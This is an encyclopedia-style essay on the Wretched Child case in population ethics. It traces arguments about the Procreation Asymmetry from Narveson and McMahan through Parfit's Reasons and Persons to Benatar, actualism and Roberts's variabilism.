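# The Wretched Child: a test case in population ethics

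## The miserable child before Parfit: Narveson, Vetter and McMahan, 1967 to 1981

The Wretched Child is an imagined person in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. His parents know before they conceive him that his life would be short and full of pain, and almost everyone agrees that they ought not to conceive him. His counterpart, the Happy Child, would have a life well worth living, and her birth would be worse for no one. Yet few people think it would be wrong for a couple not to conceive her if they would rather not.

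Derek Parfit named the Wretched Child in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but Jan Narveson had already argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) about a child who would be "miserable if born". In *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), a long review of a collection of essays, Jefferson McMahan gave the name "the Asymmetry" to the pair of judgments that a life's foreseeable misery is a strong reason not to create it and that its foreseeable happiness is no reason to create it.

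### Some terms

A life is worth living if its goods outweigh its evils for the person who lives it, and worse than nothing if the evils outweigh the goods. McMahan describes a life between the two, neither better nor worse than no life at all, as having zero value. A life that is poor, short or limited by a serious disability can still be well above zero.

Total utilitarianism, or the Total View, ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness minus suffering. Creating a child whose life would be worth 10 raises the sum by 10, and creating one whose life would be worth minus 10 lowers it by 10, so the reason to create the first child is as strong as the reason not to create the second. McMahan notes that, on this view, it would normally be wrong to remain childless.

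According to person-affecting views, the morality of well-being concerns only what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. A couple who decide against having the Happy Child seem to deprive nobody, so on these views they have done nothing wrong.

These views face a problem with a different sort of child. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), Parfit imagined a woman with a temporary illness that would disable any child she conceived now. If she waited two months, she would have a healthy child. If she does not wait, her child cannot say that he would have been healthy if she had, because a child conceived two months later, from a different egg and sperm, would have been someone else, as different from him as an ordinary sibling. His life is worth living and he could have had no other, so she has not made him worse off. Most people still think that she should have waited.

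The same applies to policies. Parfit compared a policy that slightly raises the quality of life for about three generations and then lowers it badly with one that maintains it over the long term. The choice between them changes who marries whom and when they conceive, so eventually entirely different people exist under each policy. The people who inherit the damage would never have existed under the better policy, so the choice is worse for none of them. Parfit called this the Identity Objection. Philosophers now call it the non-identity problem, in which a choice that changes who is born may be worse for no one and still seem wrong.

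The miserable child looks like an easier case. He too could have had no other life, but it is hard to deny that a child in constant agony has a complaint. It is also hard, though, to say what that complaint is.

### Narveson's argument

Narveson was answering a stock objection to utilitarianism, that if happiness is what matters, we must be obliged to have as many children as possible, so long as they would be more happy than miserable. He first set aside the good that a child might do for others. A boy who would bring peace to the world may be well worth having, but the reason to have him would be the benefit to other people. The objection works only if the child's own happiness is a reason for having him.

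Narveson read Bentham and Mill as wanting everyone to be as happy as possible. Stated formally, this means that for any person, if that person exists, he should be as happy as possible, so it does not require anyone to create more people.

Narveson denies that a happy child increases the general happiness by raising the average. Suppose *N* people have total happiness *H*, and the average *H*/*N* is 1. A child with a happiness of 2 raises the average to (*H* + 2)/(*N* + 1), which is a little over 1. Narveson compares this to a story about a country called Fervia, whose king announces that something will soon make the Fervians much happier on average. A Martian city full of extremely happy people then joins the country. The average rises, but none of the original Fervians gains anything. "Fervians" meant one group in the king's promise and a larger group in the result. Narveson thinks that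 anyone who counts a happy baby as an increase in the general happiness has been misled by the same shift in meaning.

Narveson argues that the baby's birth has not increased the baby's happiness or anyone else's. To be happier "as a result of being born", the baby would have to have been less happy before, but he had no earlier condition to compare with this one.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had admitted that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings. Narveson treated this preference as a matter of taste, like wanting children. He argued that duties arise once there are people to owe them to, and that nobody has a duty to create duties. Similarly, we ought to keep our promises, but it doesn't follow that we ought to make as many as we can. Johann Frick (2014) later took up this comparison in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*.

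If being born cannot make a child happier, it cannot make him more miserable either. Narveson accepted that parents therefore do not inflict pain on a child merely by giving birth to him, even if he is in pain for the rest of his life. This seemed to undermine any duty not to have the miserable child, and Narveson admitted that such a duty would look "rather peculiar". To defend it, he turned to the logic of duties.

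The duty to relieve suffering has the form "for every person, if that person is suffering, reduce his suffering". Any statement of the form "for all *x*, if *Fx* then *Gx*" is equivalent to "for all *x*, either not *Fx* or *Gx*". So we comply with the duty if nobody is suffering, or if we help everyone who is. We break it only if someone exists who suffers and whom we fail to help.

By this reasoning, a couple who do not have the Happy Child leave no one for whom a duty has gone unfulfilled. That would hold even if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, since Jones cannot fail in that duty to his son if he has no son. A couple who have the miserable child do break a duty, because their child exists and is miserable, and they could have prevented it.

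That last step has a gap. Narveson said he understood the duty to reduce suffering as a duty to try. Parents who conceive a child with an incurable disease and then nurse him devotedly have tried as hard as anyone could. If they have still breached the duty, it must also include preventing his suffering, which they could have done only by not conceiving him. That may be a good duty, but it is much less clearly a duty to do something for somebody.

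Narveson's two examples also differ more than he acknowledged. In one, the parents know that the child would have a painful hereditary disease all his life. In the other, they are destitute and unemployable and live in a slum. The disease could make a life worse than nothing if the pain is bad enough, but it is much more doubtful that the slum could. Narveson wrote of underfeeding, disease, filth and "equally wretched persons" for company, but plenty of people have grown up amid all of that and been glad to be alive. He never claimed that either life would be worse than nothing, and his argument did not require it. He included the slum because the parents there would do some of the harm themselves, by underfeeding the child and exposing him to disease, and so would break the duty not to inflict misery as well as the duty to relieve it.

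Narveson also didn't need to give suffering more weight than happiness, because his argument depends on the logical form of duties, which applies equally to happiness. If there were a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, a couple could not break it by staying childless, but they would break it by having any child they knew would fall short of the greatest happiness possible. Narveson saw this, asked "And of how many people can't this be foreseen?", and took it as an argument against there being any such duty. That fits poorly with his summary of classical utilitarianism, eight pages earlier, as the view that everyone should be as happy as possible. The form of duties explains why creating someone can break a duty when declining to create someone cannot. But creating a miserable child breaks a duty, and creating a moderately happy one doesn't, only because the two duties Narveson chose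 are about suffering.

Timothy Sprigge found a different weakness in 1968, and James Sterba later sharpened it. Ernest Partridge (1995) sets out their objection in *To Be or Not to Be*. The usual defence of a couple who don't have the Happy Child is that nobody exists to reproach them. But nobody exists to thank a couple for not having the miserable child either, whereas the Happy Child, if born, can thank her parents. If the absence of a person excuses the first couple, it should also deny the second any credit. Partridge thought that Narveson repeated his position in later writings without answering this. I would press the objection less strongly against the 1967 paper, which was about breaking duties rather than receiving thanks, but it then becomes a question about why no duty favours creating happy people.

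### Vetter's conclusion

Narveson concluded that it is wrong to have children who we know would suffer. He gave no threshold for how much suffering it takes, and every life contains some, so the conclusion as Narveson worded it would make many decisions to have a child wrong.

Hermann Vetter (1969), in *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, argued that the basic postulate of utilitarianism fails when the question is whether to bring someone into existence, and that it needs further axioms. His axioms implied that, considering only the child's own utility, it is morally preferable to have no children. He accepted this result and still recommended having no children after counting the parents' utility.

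Narveson's premises lead to the same conclusion. No parent can be sure how a child's life will go. Parents fulfill no duty by creating a child whose life goes well, but they break one if the child's life goes badly. Staying childless breaks no duty either way. As far as the child is concerned, then, not having him is never worse and may be better.

Sprigge had called it absurd to conclude that having children is nearly always wrong. Vetter, in a passage that Simon Knutsson (2024) quotes with approval, refused to require that any ethics permit having children. By 1971 he had gone further. In a two-page note with the same title as Narveson's paper, he denied that the existence of mankind is a value in itself and said that its end would extinguish all suffering. It would end only human suffering, and Knutsson points out that Vetter seems to have forgotten animals. Narveson had also said in 1967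 that a universe with people in it is not morally better than one without, but he had not said that it was worse.

Narveson answers this kind of conclusion most clearly in a much later paper, *Population and Having Children Now* (2017). There he responds to David Benatar, who holds that it is always better never to exist, since only those who exist can come to harm. Narveson asks why it isn't good enough that the good in a life outweighs the bad. Dentists hurt their patients, and the patients think the working teeth are worth it. This reply is sensible, but it does not fit the duties he set out in 1967, because a duty to prevent suffering, taken alone, does not let happiness in the same life make up for the suffering. To block Vetter's conclusion, one has to say that the duty covers only lives worse than nothing, and then the child's happiness counts after all, at least as offsetting his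 pain.

### Revisions in the 1970s

Narveson returned to the subject in *Moral problems of population* (1973). His well-known line, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people," dates from this period. John Broome (2005) calls the idea behind it the intuition of neutrality and considers it our most common intuition about adding people. The slogan covers only the Happy Child and leaves open whether we are also neutral about making miserable people.

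Peter Singer also tried to answer that with a person-affecting theory. His miserable child is so diseased that he "would be better off dead", and Singer explained the wrong of conceiving him by the effects on others: the parents would later have to kill the child for his own sake, and infanticide tends to have bad consequences. Parfit supposed instead that a hospital keeps the child alive and that his case slightly advances medical research. The effects on others may then be slightly good, and Singer would have to say that the child's predictable misery counts for nothing in the decision to conceive him. Parfit allowed that one might instead say that conceiving the child harms him. But Singer and Narveson could not say this without giving up their way of avoiding the Total View, which depended on denying that conceiving a person affects him.

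In *On maximizing happiness*, Jonathan Bennett (1978) located the wrong of conceiving a miserable child in the misery that an actual person would undergo if the parents went ahead. He held that whether an act is obligatory depends only on the well-being of those who would exist if nobody performed it. So the Happy Child's happiness cannot oblige her parents to conceive her, because she would not exist if they did not. The miserable child would exist if his parents did not refrain, so his misery can oblige them to refrain. This rule implies both halves of the Asymmetry, much as Narveson's logic of duties did. Bennett defended the rule mainly by arguing that it is harmless. McMahan replied that it is not, because it gives the wrong answer wherever a choice changes who will be born.

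### McMahan's objection

McMahan defined the Asymmetry as the view that the fact that a person's life would be worse than no life is a strong moral reason against conceiving them, while the fact that it would be worth living gives "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" in favour. Someone who thinks a happy life counts for a little can accept this version. Later statements, including Frick's, usually omit the qualification in brackets.

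McMahan was considering Narveson's third attempt at a theory, from 1978. Narveson held that additions to the population should not come at the expense of those who exist anyway. He also thought people ought to have a child if the gain to everyone else would exceed the loss to everyone, including the child, and by a larger margin than under any alternative. Otherwise the decision was up to the parents, except that if they could choose which child to have, they should have the happier one.

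It is unclear what "the cost to the newcomer" can mean, because Narveson still denied that conception can benefit or harm anyone. On that premise, a couple who decline to have the Happy Child do nothing bad for her, as Narveson wanted, but a couple who conceive the miserable child do nothing bad for him either. The theory therefore explains only half of the Asymmetry. The 1967 argument is open to the same objection, because Narveson said there that a moral reason requires a change in the happiness of somebody affected, and by his own account being born does not change the miserable child's happiness.

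In 2017 Narveson more or less accepted the consequence. He now says that expecting a child to have a bad life is no bar to having it, since there is nobody yet to be worse off, and he turns to the burdens the parents may place on other people. He says that a baby foreseeably born with a horrible disease that will soon kill it is a different case, but he doesn't explain how. He also now calls the existence of people with good lives a good thing and a reason to create them, and he no longer quite holds either half of the Asymmetry, though he was the first to argue for both.

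In 1978 Narveson had a further argument, that "duties must always be duties to someone". McMahan found that this makes matters worse. If a couple do their duty and have no miserable child, the child never exists, so there is no one to whom they owed the duty. Narveson wanted the principle to rule out a duty to create happy people, but it also rules out the duty not to create miserable ones.

McMahan's proposed repair requires only that when someone breaks a duty, there is a person whom the breach wrongs. This person, the complainant, exists or will exist, and the act is bad or worse for them. Conceiving the miserable child produces a complainant, while not conceiving the Happy Child produces none. Drawing on unpublished work by Parfit, McMahan called the corresponding reading of the person-affecting view its narrow version. Parfit called a similar principle the Narrow Principle in 1984.

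The repair works only if being conceived can be bad for someone, and McMahan thought Narveson had given up on this idea too easily. Although "worse for him" requires two states to compare, "bad for him" may not. A life can be bad for the person living it even though never existing would not have been better for him. McMahan did not claim to have proved this, but he held that the opposite was far from obvious.

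McMahan also asked how bad it could be to conceive a wretched child. L. W. Sumner, with Narveson's agreement, had credited conception with only a fraction of what follows in a life, just as each of a hundred voters might claim a hundredth of the credit for an election that needed every vote. McMahan answered that if any one of those votes were missing, the candidate would not be elected at all. So if a child would be utterly wretched for his whole life, all of that misery should be weighed against whatever others would gain from his birth, because his parents would avoid all of it by not conceiving him.

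With those changes, the narrow version supports the whole Asymmetry, but it still does not imply that the woman in Parfit's example should wait two months. Under Narveson's rule about choosing the happier child, she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has a life worth living and no other child exists to be worse off, so no one has a complaint.

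## Parfit's Wretched Child, 1984

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) looked for a theory of beneficence, which he called Theory X, that would explain why this woman ought to wait even though her child would have no complaint. Theory X also had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, his name for the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The Total View implies this conclusion because enough small amounts of happiness add up to more than any fixed sum. Many people would add that the theory should explain the Asymmetry, and Parfit introduced the Wretched Child to state this further aim.

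### The two children

A woman knows that if she has a child, he will be so diseased that his life will be worse than nothing. He will never develop, he will live for only a few years, and nobody will be able to relieve all of his pain.

Parfit did not explain why he chose these details, but each removes a defence that the woman might offer. She knows what will happen, so she cannot say that she took a reasonable risk, as every parent does. She cannot plan to cure the child or keep him comfortable. Nor can she hope that he will come to think his life worthwhile despite the pain, as many people with painful illnesses do, because he will never be able to think about his life. He will die before his life could get better. His early death also keeps his total suffering fairly small. Decades of the same pain would be worse, but most people conclude that she should not conceive him even though his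 life would be short.

The phrase "worse than nothing" troubles some philosophers because it seems to compare a life with no life. Parfit thought it clearly wrong to conceive this child even if we reject the phrase. He thought it wrong mostly because of how bad the child's life would be, and much less because of the effects on other people. That seems right, since a rich woman with no relatives, whose child would burden nobody, would have almost as strong a reason not to conceive him as a poor woman with a large family.

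Parfit set up the Happy Child just as carefully. The couple would love her, and given the world's population, one more person would not, on balance, make things worse for anyone else. The couple have their own reasons for and against having her, such as their careers, and they believe that doing so would be neither better nor worse for them. Because everything else is so evenly balanced, even a slight moral reason to have her could settle the matter.

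Some writers held that the couple have no duty to have the Happy Child, although it would be morally better if they did. Others held that the couple have no moral reason to have her, and Parfit reserved the name "the Asymmetry" for this stricter view. McMahan's definition had left room for a weak reason. Parfit called the Asymmetry "alleged" in his section title and reported that many people believe it, without saying that he did.

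### Explaining the Asymmetry

Parfit discussed how to explain the Asymmetry only in a long endnote, because he had already rejected the principle he thought explained it best.

If bringing a person into existence can be neither good nor bad for that person, as Narveson supposed, the wrong of having the Wretched Child must lie in the suffering itself. We would then need a principle against increasing total suffering, which Parfit called the Total Suffering Principle. He thought it would be hard to accept this principle and completely reject a matching one about happiness. Yet if we accept the matching principle, the couple do have a reason to have the Happy Child, because she would increase total happiness.

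Giving suffering more weight than happiness does not establish the Asymmetry. Even if misery counted a thousand times as much as an equal amount of joy, joy would still count for something, so the couple would still have a reason to have a happy child. To defend the Asymmetry this way, one has to say that happiness gives no reason at all. Parfit found this implausible, but his only argument against it was the parallel with suffering, which would not persuade someone who shared Vetter's view of having children.

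Parfit preferred an explanation that used the Narrow Principle, which holds that an outcome is worse for people if it is worse for, or bad for, the people who exist in it. If the woman has the Wretched Child, he exists, and his existence is bad for him. If the couple do not have the Happy Child, that outcome is not worse for, or bad for, anyone who exists in it. This is close to McMahan's requirement that a wrong act must leave a complainant.

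The Narrow Principle is different from the common belief that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. If a doctor withholds a benefit from a patient, that is worse for the patient, so under the Narrow Principle it counts against what the doctor did. The couple's decision differs only because no child exists for whom it is worse.

Like McMahan's, this explanation requires that existing can be bad for someone. In 1976 Parfit had said only that we might "perhaps" claim that conceiving a child harms him if his life would be worse than nothing. By 1984 he had an argument based on someone who is dying in pain and may decide that his remaining weeks would be worse than nothing. This person can consider what lies ahead and decide whether he wants to go through it, without having to compare it with what it would be like to be dead. Parfit thought that if part of a life can be bad in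 this way, a whole life can be too.

A critic might object that we benefit or harm people only if we make them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been at that time. If the dead are not badly off, this rule implies that we do not benefit a drowning child by saving his life. Most people would make an exception for saving a life, and Parfit saw no reason why we could not make another for starting one. He was writing mainly about benefits, and he claimed only that it is defensible to think starting a life can benefit or harm the person who lives it. This view is easier to defend for the Wretched Child than for the Happy Child, since it is very hard to deny that years of pain are bad for the child who feels them.

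### Sterba's objection

Parfit (1982), in *Future generations*, had already suggested this explanation, and James Sterba replied that it only restates the Asymmetry. He asked why we should not instead use a wide principle, on which an outcome is worse if it is less good for the people in it than the alternative would have been for the people in that alternative. On this principle, the couple's decision not to have the Happy Child does make the outcome worse, because having her would have benefited someone. Sterba thought the only ground for preferring the narrow principle was that it gives the answer defenders of the Asymmetry want, in which case they cannot also use the principle to justify that answer.

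Parfit (1987), in *A Reply to Sterba*, answered that theories about what morality is provide other grounds. According to T. M. Scanlon, our basic moral motive is the desire to be able to justify our actions to others on grounds that they could not reasonably reject. On this view, an act is wrong only if it affects someone in a way that we cannot justify to them. We owe the Wretched Child a justification that we cannot give. If the Happy Child never exists, there is nobody to whom we owe one. Scanlon did not devise his theory to explain the Asymmetry, so it gives independent support to the narrow principle.

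This seems a good answer to Sterba, though the Wretched Child fits Scanlon's theory a little awkwardly. The child never develops, so he could never reject anything. Parfit suggested that a guardian could complain on behalf of animals, and the child would need a guardian too.

Parfit also appealed to Richard Brandt, who proposed that an act is wrong if it would be prohibited by any moral code that fully rational people would tend to support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives. Such people would probably not prohibit acts that leave no complainant. But Brandt's rational people assume that they will exist. Parfit had objected to a similar assumption in theories on which we choose moral principles without knowing our own position in society. He wrote that assuming we shall exist whatever principle we choose is like assuming we shall be men when we choose a principle that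 would disadvantage women. By that standard, Brandt's theory gives the Asymmetry much less support than Scanlon's does.

Sterba ended by suggesting that we look for a symmetrical view that can deal with the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit replied, "Why give up so easily?" He thought that if the Asymmetry seems plausible, we should keep trying to explain it, though he believed his own explanation failed.

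### Why Parfit rejected the Narrow Principle

His main reason was the non-identity problem. One of his examples is a risky policy that raises living standards now and causes a catastrophe centuries later. The catastrophe kills thousands of people who have lives worth living and who would never have existed under a safer policy, so the Narrow Principle gives us no reason to avoid the policy. Parfit thought we clearly have such a reason, and he concluded that an act can be wrong even if it leaves no complainant.

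The principle also leads to part of the Repugnant Conclusion. If a vast population with lives barely worth living exists in place of ten billion people with wonderful lives, this is not bad for any of the people who exist. The principle therefore implies that this outcome is no worse.

Parfit's third objection concerns wretched lives directly. Suppose that either Jack or Jill will exist, but not both, and that whoever exists will have a life much worse than nothing. If Jack exists, this is bad for Jack and not good for Jill, so by the Narrow Principle it is worse than if Jill had existed. By the same reasoning, if Jill exists, this is worse than if Jack had existed. Each outcome would be worse than the other, which is impossible. In 1976 Parfit had said that person-affecting principles can contradict themselves and had promised to show this elsewhere.

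The contradiction arises because the principle covers only the people in the outcome we are judging. When we judge Jack's outcome, we count his misery and leave out the misery that Jill would otherwise have had. If Jack and Jill would both be happy, there is no contradiction, because neither outcome is bad for anyone. The words "or bad for" cause the contradiction, but without them the principle could not explain why it is wrong to have the Wretched Child.

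A principle about wrong acts, rather than worse outcomes, might escape the contradiction. Someone forced to create either Jack or Jill could perhaps answer Jack's complaint by saying that Jill would have suffered just as much. But that answer would not help with the risky policy, and Parfit relied on the non-identity problem alone in his reply to Sterba. In a paper he left unfinished when he died in 2017, he was still arguing against the claim that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one.

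This leaves Parfit without an explanation of why the couple should have no reason to have the Happy Child, but it doesn't cast doubt on the judgment that having the Wretched Child would be wrong.

### The two Hells

Parfit next tried to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by limiting the value that extra happy people can add. On this view, a lower quality of life is always bad. More happiness also makes the world better, but its value within any period has an upper limit, which a population of ten billion more or less reaches. The size of a vast population therefore can't make up for its members having lives barely worth living.

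To test whether suffering could have a similar limit, Parfit imagined two ways human history might end. In Hell One, ten innocent people are alive at the end, and each spends fifty years in great agony. In Hell Two, there are ten million innocent people, and each suffers just as intensely but for one day less.

Each person in Hell Two has about 0.005 per cent less agony, so the average life there is slightly better. Someone certain to live in one of the Hells, who cared only about himself, should choose Hell Two. But Hell One contains 500 years of agony in total, and Hell Two contains nearly 500 million. Parfit thought Hell Two obviously worse, and concluded that we cannot judge such outcomes by the average quality of life alone.

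Someone could resist this by claiming that extra suffering stops mattering once there is enough of it. On that view, if millions of people were already in agony, it would not be bad for one more person to suffer the same way. Parfit found this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. He held that another person's agony is just as bad however many others are suffering.

Parfit placed no limit on the badness of what he called uncompensated suffering, which is suffering in a life not worth living. Most good lives contain some intense pain. If all pain counted without limit while the value of happiness had a limit, a large enough population of people far happier than we are would be worse than the present one, just because each of them had some days of pain. Parfit, developing an argument by Richard Sikora, called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. To avoid it, he claimed that suffering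 does not make the world worse when it is part of an extra life worth living. The pain is still bad for the person who feels it, and the life would have been better without it, but the good things in that life outweigh it.

The Wretched Child's suffering is uncompensated, because nothing in his life outweighs it. Parfit added that other people's happiness cannot make it less bad.

### The Absurd Conclusion

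Parfit imagined an enormous future population, spread over many planets like Earth, in which nearly everyone has a far better life than most people have today. One person in every ten billion is like the Wretched Child, or has a lifelong mental illness that makes his life worse than nothing. Nobody inflicted this on him to benefit the others, and they do what they can to relieve his pain. Such people are much rarer than in the actual world.

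Some invented numbers show what follows if the value of happiness has a limit and the badness of uncompensated suffering has none. Suppose that happiness can add at most 100 to the value of any century, that ten billion fortunate people are enough to reach that limit, and that each wretched life counts as minus 1. A century with ten billion fortunate people and one wretched person is then worth 99. If a second such group lives in that century, the happiness still counts as 100, but there are two wretched people, so the century is worth 98. With 100 groups it is worth zero, and with 101 it is worth minus 1. By this reckoning, it would then be better if nobody lived in that century.

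Now suppose the same 101 groups live one after another, each in its own century. Every century is worth 99, and together they are worth 101 × 99, or 9,999. There are just as many people, with exactly the same lives, and the only difference is when they live. Yet the crowded century would be bad and the long history very good. This is the Absurd Conclusion, which Parfit could not believe. He considered whether inequality might explain the difference, since inequality between contemporaries may be worse than inequality between people in different centuries. But in both cases one person in each ten billion is much worse off than the rest, so he thought the inequality was the same.

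Philosophers have discussed this conclusion much less than the Repugnant Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, point out that applying a single limit to all of history would remove the oddity about time. In the example above, the 101 groups would then be worth minus 1 whenever they lived. But a single group would still be worth 99, so it could be good that there is life on Earth and bad that there is also life on many other planets where people live equally well. Beard and Kaczmarek find this just as absurd, and it is hard to disagree. The limit on happiness causes the problem, whatever period it covers.

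### Removing the limit

Parfit's remedy was to remove that limit. If each group's happiness always counts as 100, the 101 groups are worth 9,999 whether they live together or in turn. He could also have treated happiness and suffering alike by limiting the badness of suffering, but he rejected that option because of the two Hells.

Without the limit, however, the Repugnant Conclusion returns, because enough lives barely worth living could again outweigh ten billion wonderful ones. Parfit therefore considered a Valueless Level, somewhere above the point where life becomes worth living. A life below this level may be good for the person who lives it, but its existence does not make the world better.

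This has an absurd implication. A future would be worse than one with no people in it even if, for every wretched person, there were ten billion people whose lives were worth living but fell just short of the Valueless Level. Those ten billion lives would count for nothing, while each wretched life would count against the whole. Parfit could make this less absurd by lowering the Valueless Level close to the point where life stops being worth living. But a large enough population just above the level would still be better than ten billion people with superb lives, and this becomes more repugnant as the level is lowered.

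Parfit also considered a Lexical View, which holds that every life worth living has some value but no number of mediocre lives is worth as much as one blissful life. This leads to much the same result. He argued that if ten billion mediocre lives are worth less than one blissful life, then one life of uncompensated suffering more than outweighs them. He concluded that he had only partly solved the problem.

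More than thirty years later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) returned to views on which each additional good life adds less value than the one before. He again objected that the badness of more wretched lives would never decline. He accepted some asymmetries between suffering and happiness, but thought that we can neither apply such a view to bad lives nor restrict it to good ones.

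By then Parfit had come to reject views like the one with the Valueless Level. He objected that if lives in a certain range add no value, it would be no worse if people in that range had lives barely worth living instead of nearly good ones. In 1984 he had answered a similar objection by saying that a higher quality of life is always better in itself, and it is not obvious why that answer would no longer work. He now favoured a version of the Lexical View and claimed that anyone's existence is in itself good if that person's life is worth living. If so, the Happy Child's existence would make the world better in one way, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that her parents have no moral reason to have her.

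## Later attempts to explain the Asymmetry, and reasons to give it up

The Wretched Child's life is almost entirely bad, but most lives are a mixture. Suppose that a possible child would have 80 units of good in her life and 20 of bad. She would be glad to be alive, and nearly everyone thinks that her parents may have her. But if the good things in a life are no reason to create it, and the bad things are a reason not to, then the child's own life gives her parents a reason not to have her and no reason to have her. The same would be true of any child who will ever feel any pain. Parents could then justify having children only by the benefits to other people.

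### Cancelling without counting in favour

McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, pointed out that defenders of the Asymmetry have to avoid this result, and can do so only by giving the goods in a life an odd role. The 80 units of good must cancel the 20 of bad, so that the parents may have the child. The remaining 60 must then count for nothing, because otherwise the parents would have a reason to have her. Likewise, if the child had 1,000 units of good and 20 of bad, the remaining 980 would have to count for nothing.

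In other cases, goods both make up for what is bad and give us reasons to act. The benefit of a painful operation, for example, makes up for the pain and is also the reason to operate. McMahan found it "strikingly ad hoc" to say that goods have only one of these functions when we are deciding whether to create someone. He thought nobody had tried to explain the difference because nobody had asked about it, and he admitted that he could not explain it himself.

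A defender could reply that parents should judge a life as a whole. The Narrow Principle already does this, since existing is not bad for a child whose life has 80 units of good and 20 of bad. This makes mixed lives look less puzzling, but it doesn't explain why parents have a reason not to have a child whose life would be bad overall and no reason to have one whose life would be good overall.

### Benatar's conclusion

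In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar accepted the result that others wanted to avoid, and concluded that coming into existence is always a harm. If a child exists, her pain is bad, and if she never exists, the absence of that pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it. Her pleasure would be good if she existed, but its absence is not bad if she never exists, because nobody is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore better with respect to pain and no worse with respect to pleasure. On this view, a single pinprick would make existing worse for her than never existing, whether her life contained 80 units of good or 8,000.

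Benatar's main evidence for these four judgments is that they explain the Asymmetry. But people who find the Asymmetry plausible also believe it is fine to have a happy child, and his explanation contradicts that belief.

Benatar argues that if the absence of pleasure were bad, we would have to regret, for a happy person's sake, that she never existed, which makes no sense. McMahan objected, much as Sprigge had to Narveson, that we cannot be relieved for the sake of a miserable person who never existed either. Benatar could say instead that the absence of pain is good for the world rather than for anyone in particular, but he would then have to explain why pleasure is not good in the same way. He told McMahan that he did not base his view on what is good for the world.

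Christopher Belshaw reached a similar conclusion in 2024 with a different argument. He holds that we have a reason to bring about good things only when someone wants them. A baby cannot want its future pleasures, so those pleasures cannot make up for its pains, even if they come only an hour later. He concludes that, considering only the baby, we should not start its life, and that if we have started it, we should end it.

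McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, replied with a case in which we could arrange for an infant to receive a large benefit at age thirty, without burdening anyone. The infant cannot want the benefit, but we surely have some reason to arrange it. If later goods can matter to an infant in this way, it is hard to see why they could never offset its pains.

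### Actualism

Actualists hold that only people who have existed, do exist or will exist matter morally. If a couple decide against having the Happy Child, she never exists, so on this view they had no reason to have her. The difficulty is that the Wretched Child's parents are deciding whether he will ever exist.

Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, treats people as merely possible until we create them. On this reading, actualism gives the parents no reason not to have the Wretched Child. We could say instead that he counts if he will in fact exist. Parents who conceive him would then act against a strong reason not to, but parents who decide against conceiving him would have had no such reason. A woman would therefore need to know whether she was going to conceive him before she could know what reasons she had.

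Some early defenders of views like this accepted that parents may conceive a miserable child, but added that someone must then end his life as soon as it begins. McMahan answered that such a child may suffer terribly before anyone can do so. He later imagined a child who would spend decades in agony and whose life nobody could end. It is very hard to believe that this child's parents had no reason to avoid conceiving him.

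Actualism also leaves the non-identity problem unsolved. Suppose a couple can have either a child whose life would be worth 60 or a different child whose life would be worth 90. Most people think the couple should have the happier child. But if they have the other, she has no complaint, and actualists have no other ground for criticising the couple.

Earl tried to make the Asymmetry acceptable to actualists by distinguishing between beginning to create someone and finishing. In his example, Anjali knows that any child she conceives in the next six months would be miserable. She wants to know what it is like to discover that she is pregnant, so she conceives, planning to end the pregnancy in the first trimester, and does so. Whatever else is wrong with this, she exposes nobody to a serious risk of a miserable life. Earl concludes that we have a strong reason not to finish creating a miserable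 person, and no reason to begin creating a happy one. Actualists can accept both claims, because by the late stages of pregnancy there is an actual individual to protect.

Earl considers an objection about a dying scientist who has built a machine that will fertilise an egg and then gestate the baby without further help. If the scientist switches it on, the baby will have a miserable life. Nobody exists yet for him to finish creating, so the revised principle does not require him to leave the machine off. Earl replies that the case is extremely improbable and that the scientist may be acting wrongly for other reasons, such as adding unnecessary suffering to the universe.

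This reply is weak. A woman who cannot get an abortion is in much the same position as the scientist, and her situation is not improbable. And if adding unnecessary suffering is wrong, that already explains why nobody should conceive the Wretched Child. We would then still have to answer Parfit's question of why there is no matching reason to add happiness.

### Roberts's variabilism

Melinda Roberts (2011) tried to avoid this by saying that everyone matters, including people who never exist, but only some losses do. A person incurs a loss in one outcome if she could have had more well-being in another. On this view, which Roberts calls variabilism, the loss counts fully if the person exists in the outcome where she incurs it, and not at all if she doesn't.

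Suppose never existing counts as zero and the Wretched Child's life would be worth minus 50. If his parents have him, he loses 50 in an outcome where he exists, so his loss counts. If a couple do not have the Happy Child, whose life would be worth 60, she loses 60 in an outcome where she never exists, so her loss does not count. A child whose life would contain 80 units of good and 20 of bad loses nothing by existing, so variabilism gives no reason against having her.

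Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, discusses a case that seems to favour Roberts. We can create nobody, create Ann with a life worth 10, or create Ann with a life worth 1 and Ben with a life worth 9. The last two options have the same total, but many people would object to making Ann so much worse off in order to add Ben. Variabilism explains this because it counts Ann's loss of 9, which she bears in an outcome where she exists, but not Ben's loss if we create only Ann, since he does not exist in that outcome.

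The main objection is that the rule merely redescribes the Asymmetry. Frick and Earl object that Roberts gives no independent reason for counting only losses of this kind. She would reply that the rule rests on a deeper intuition. Suppose Ann exists and her life is barely worth living. We can give her several much better decades, or we can create Ben, who would enjoy the same amount of well-being. It seems clear that we should help Ann.

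Chappell agrees about Ann but thinks that two other explanations are better. The first is that Ann is badly off, and many people think that benefits to the badly off matter more. If we replace her with Annabelle, who is already doing very well, it is less clear that we should favour Annabelle over Ben. The second is that anyone who would still favour Annabelle may be partial to people who already exist. Both explanations require only that Ben's happiness count for less than the benefit to Ann, not that it count for nothing.

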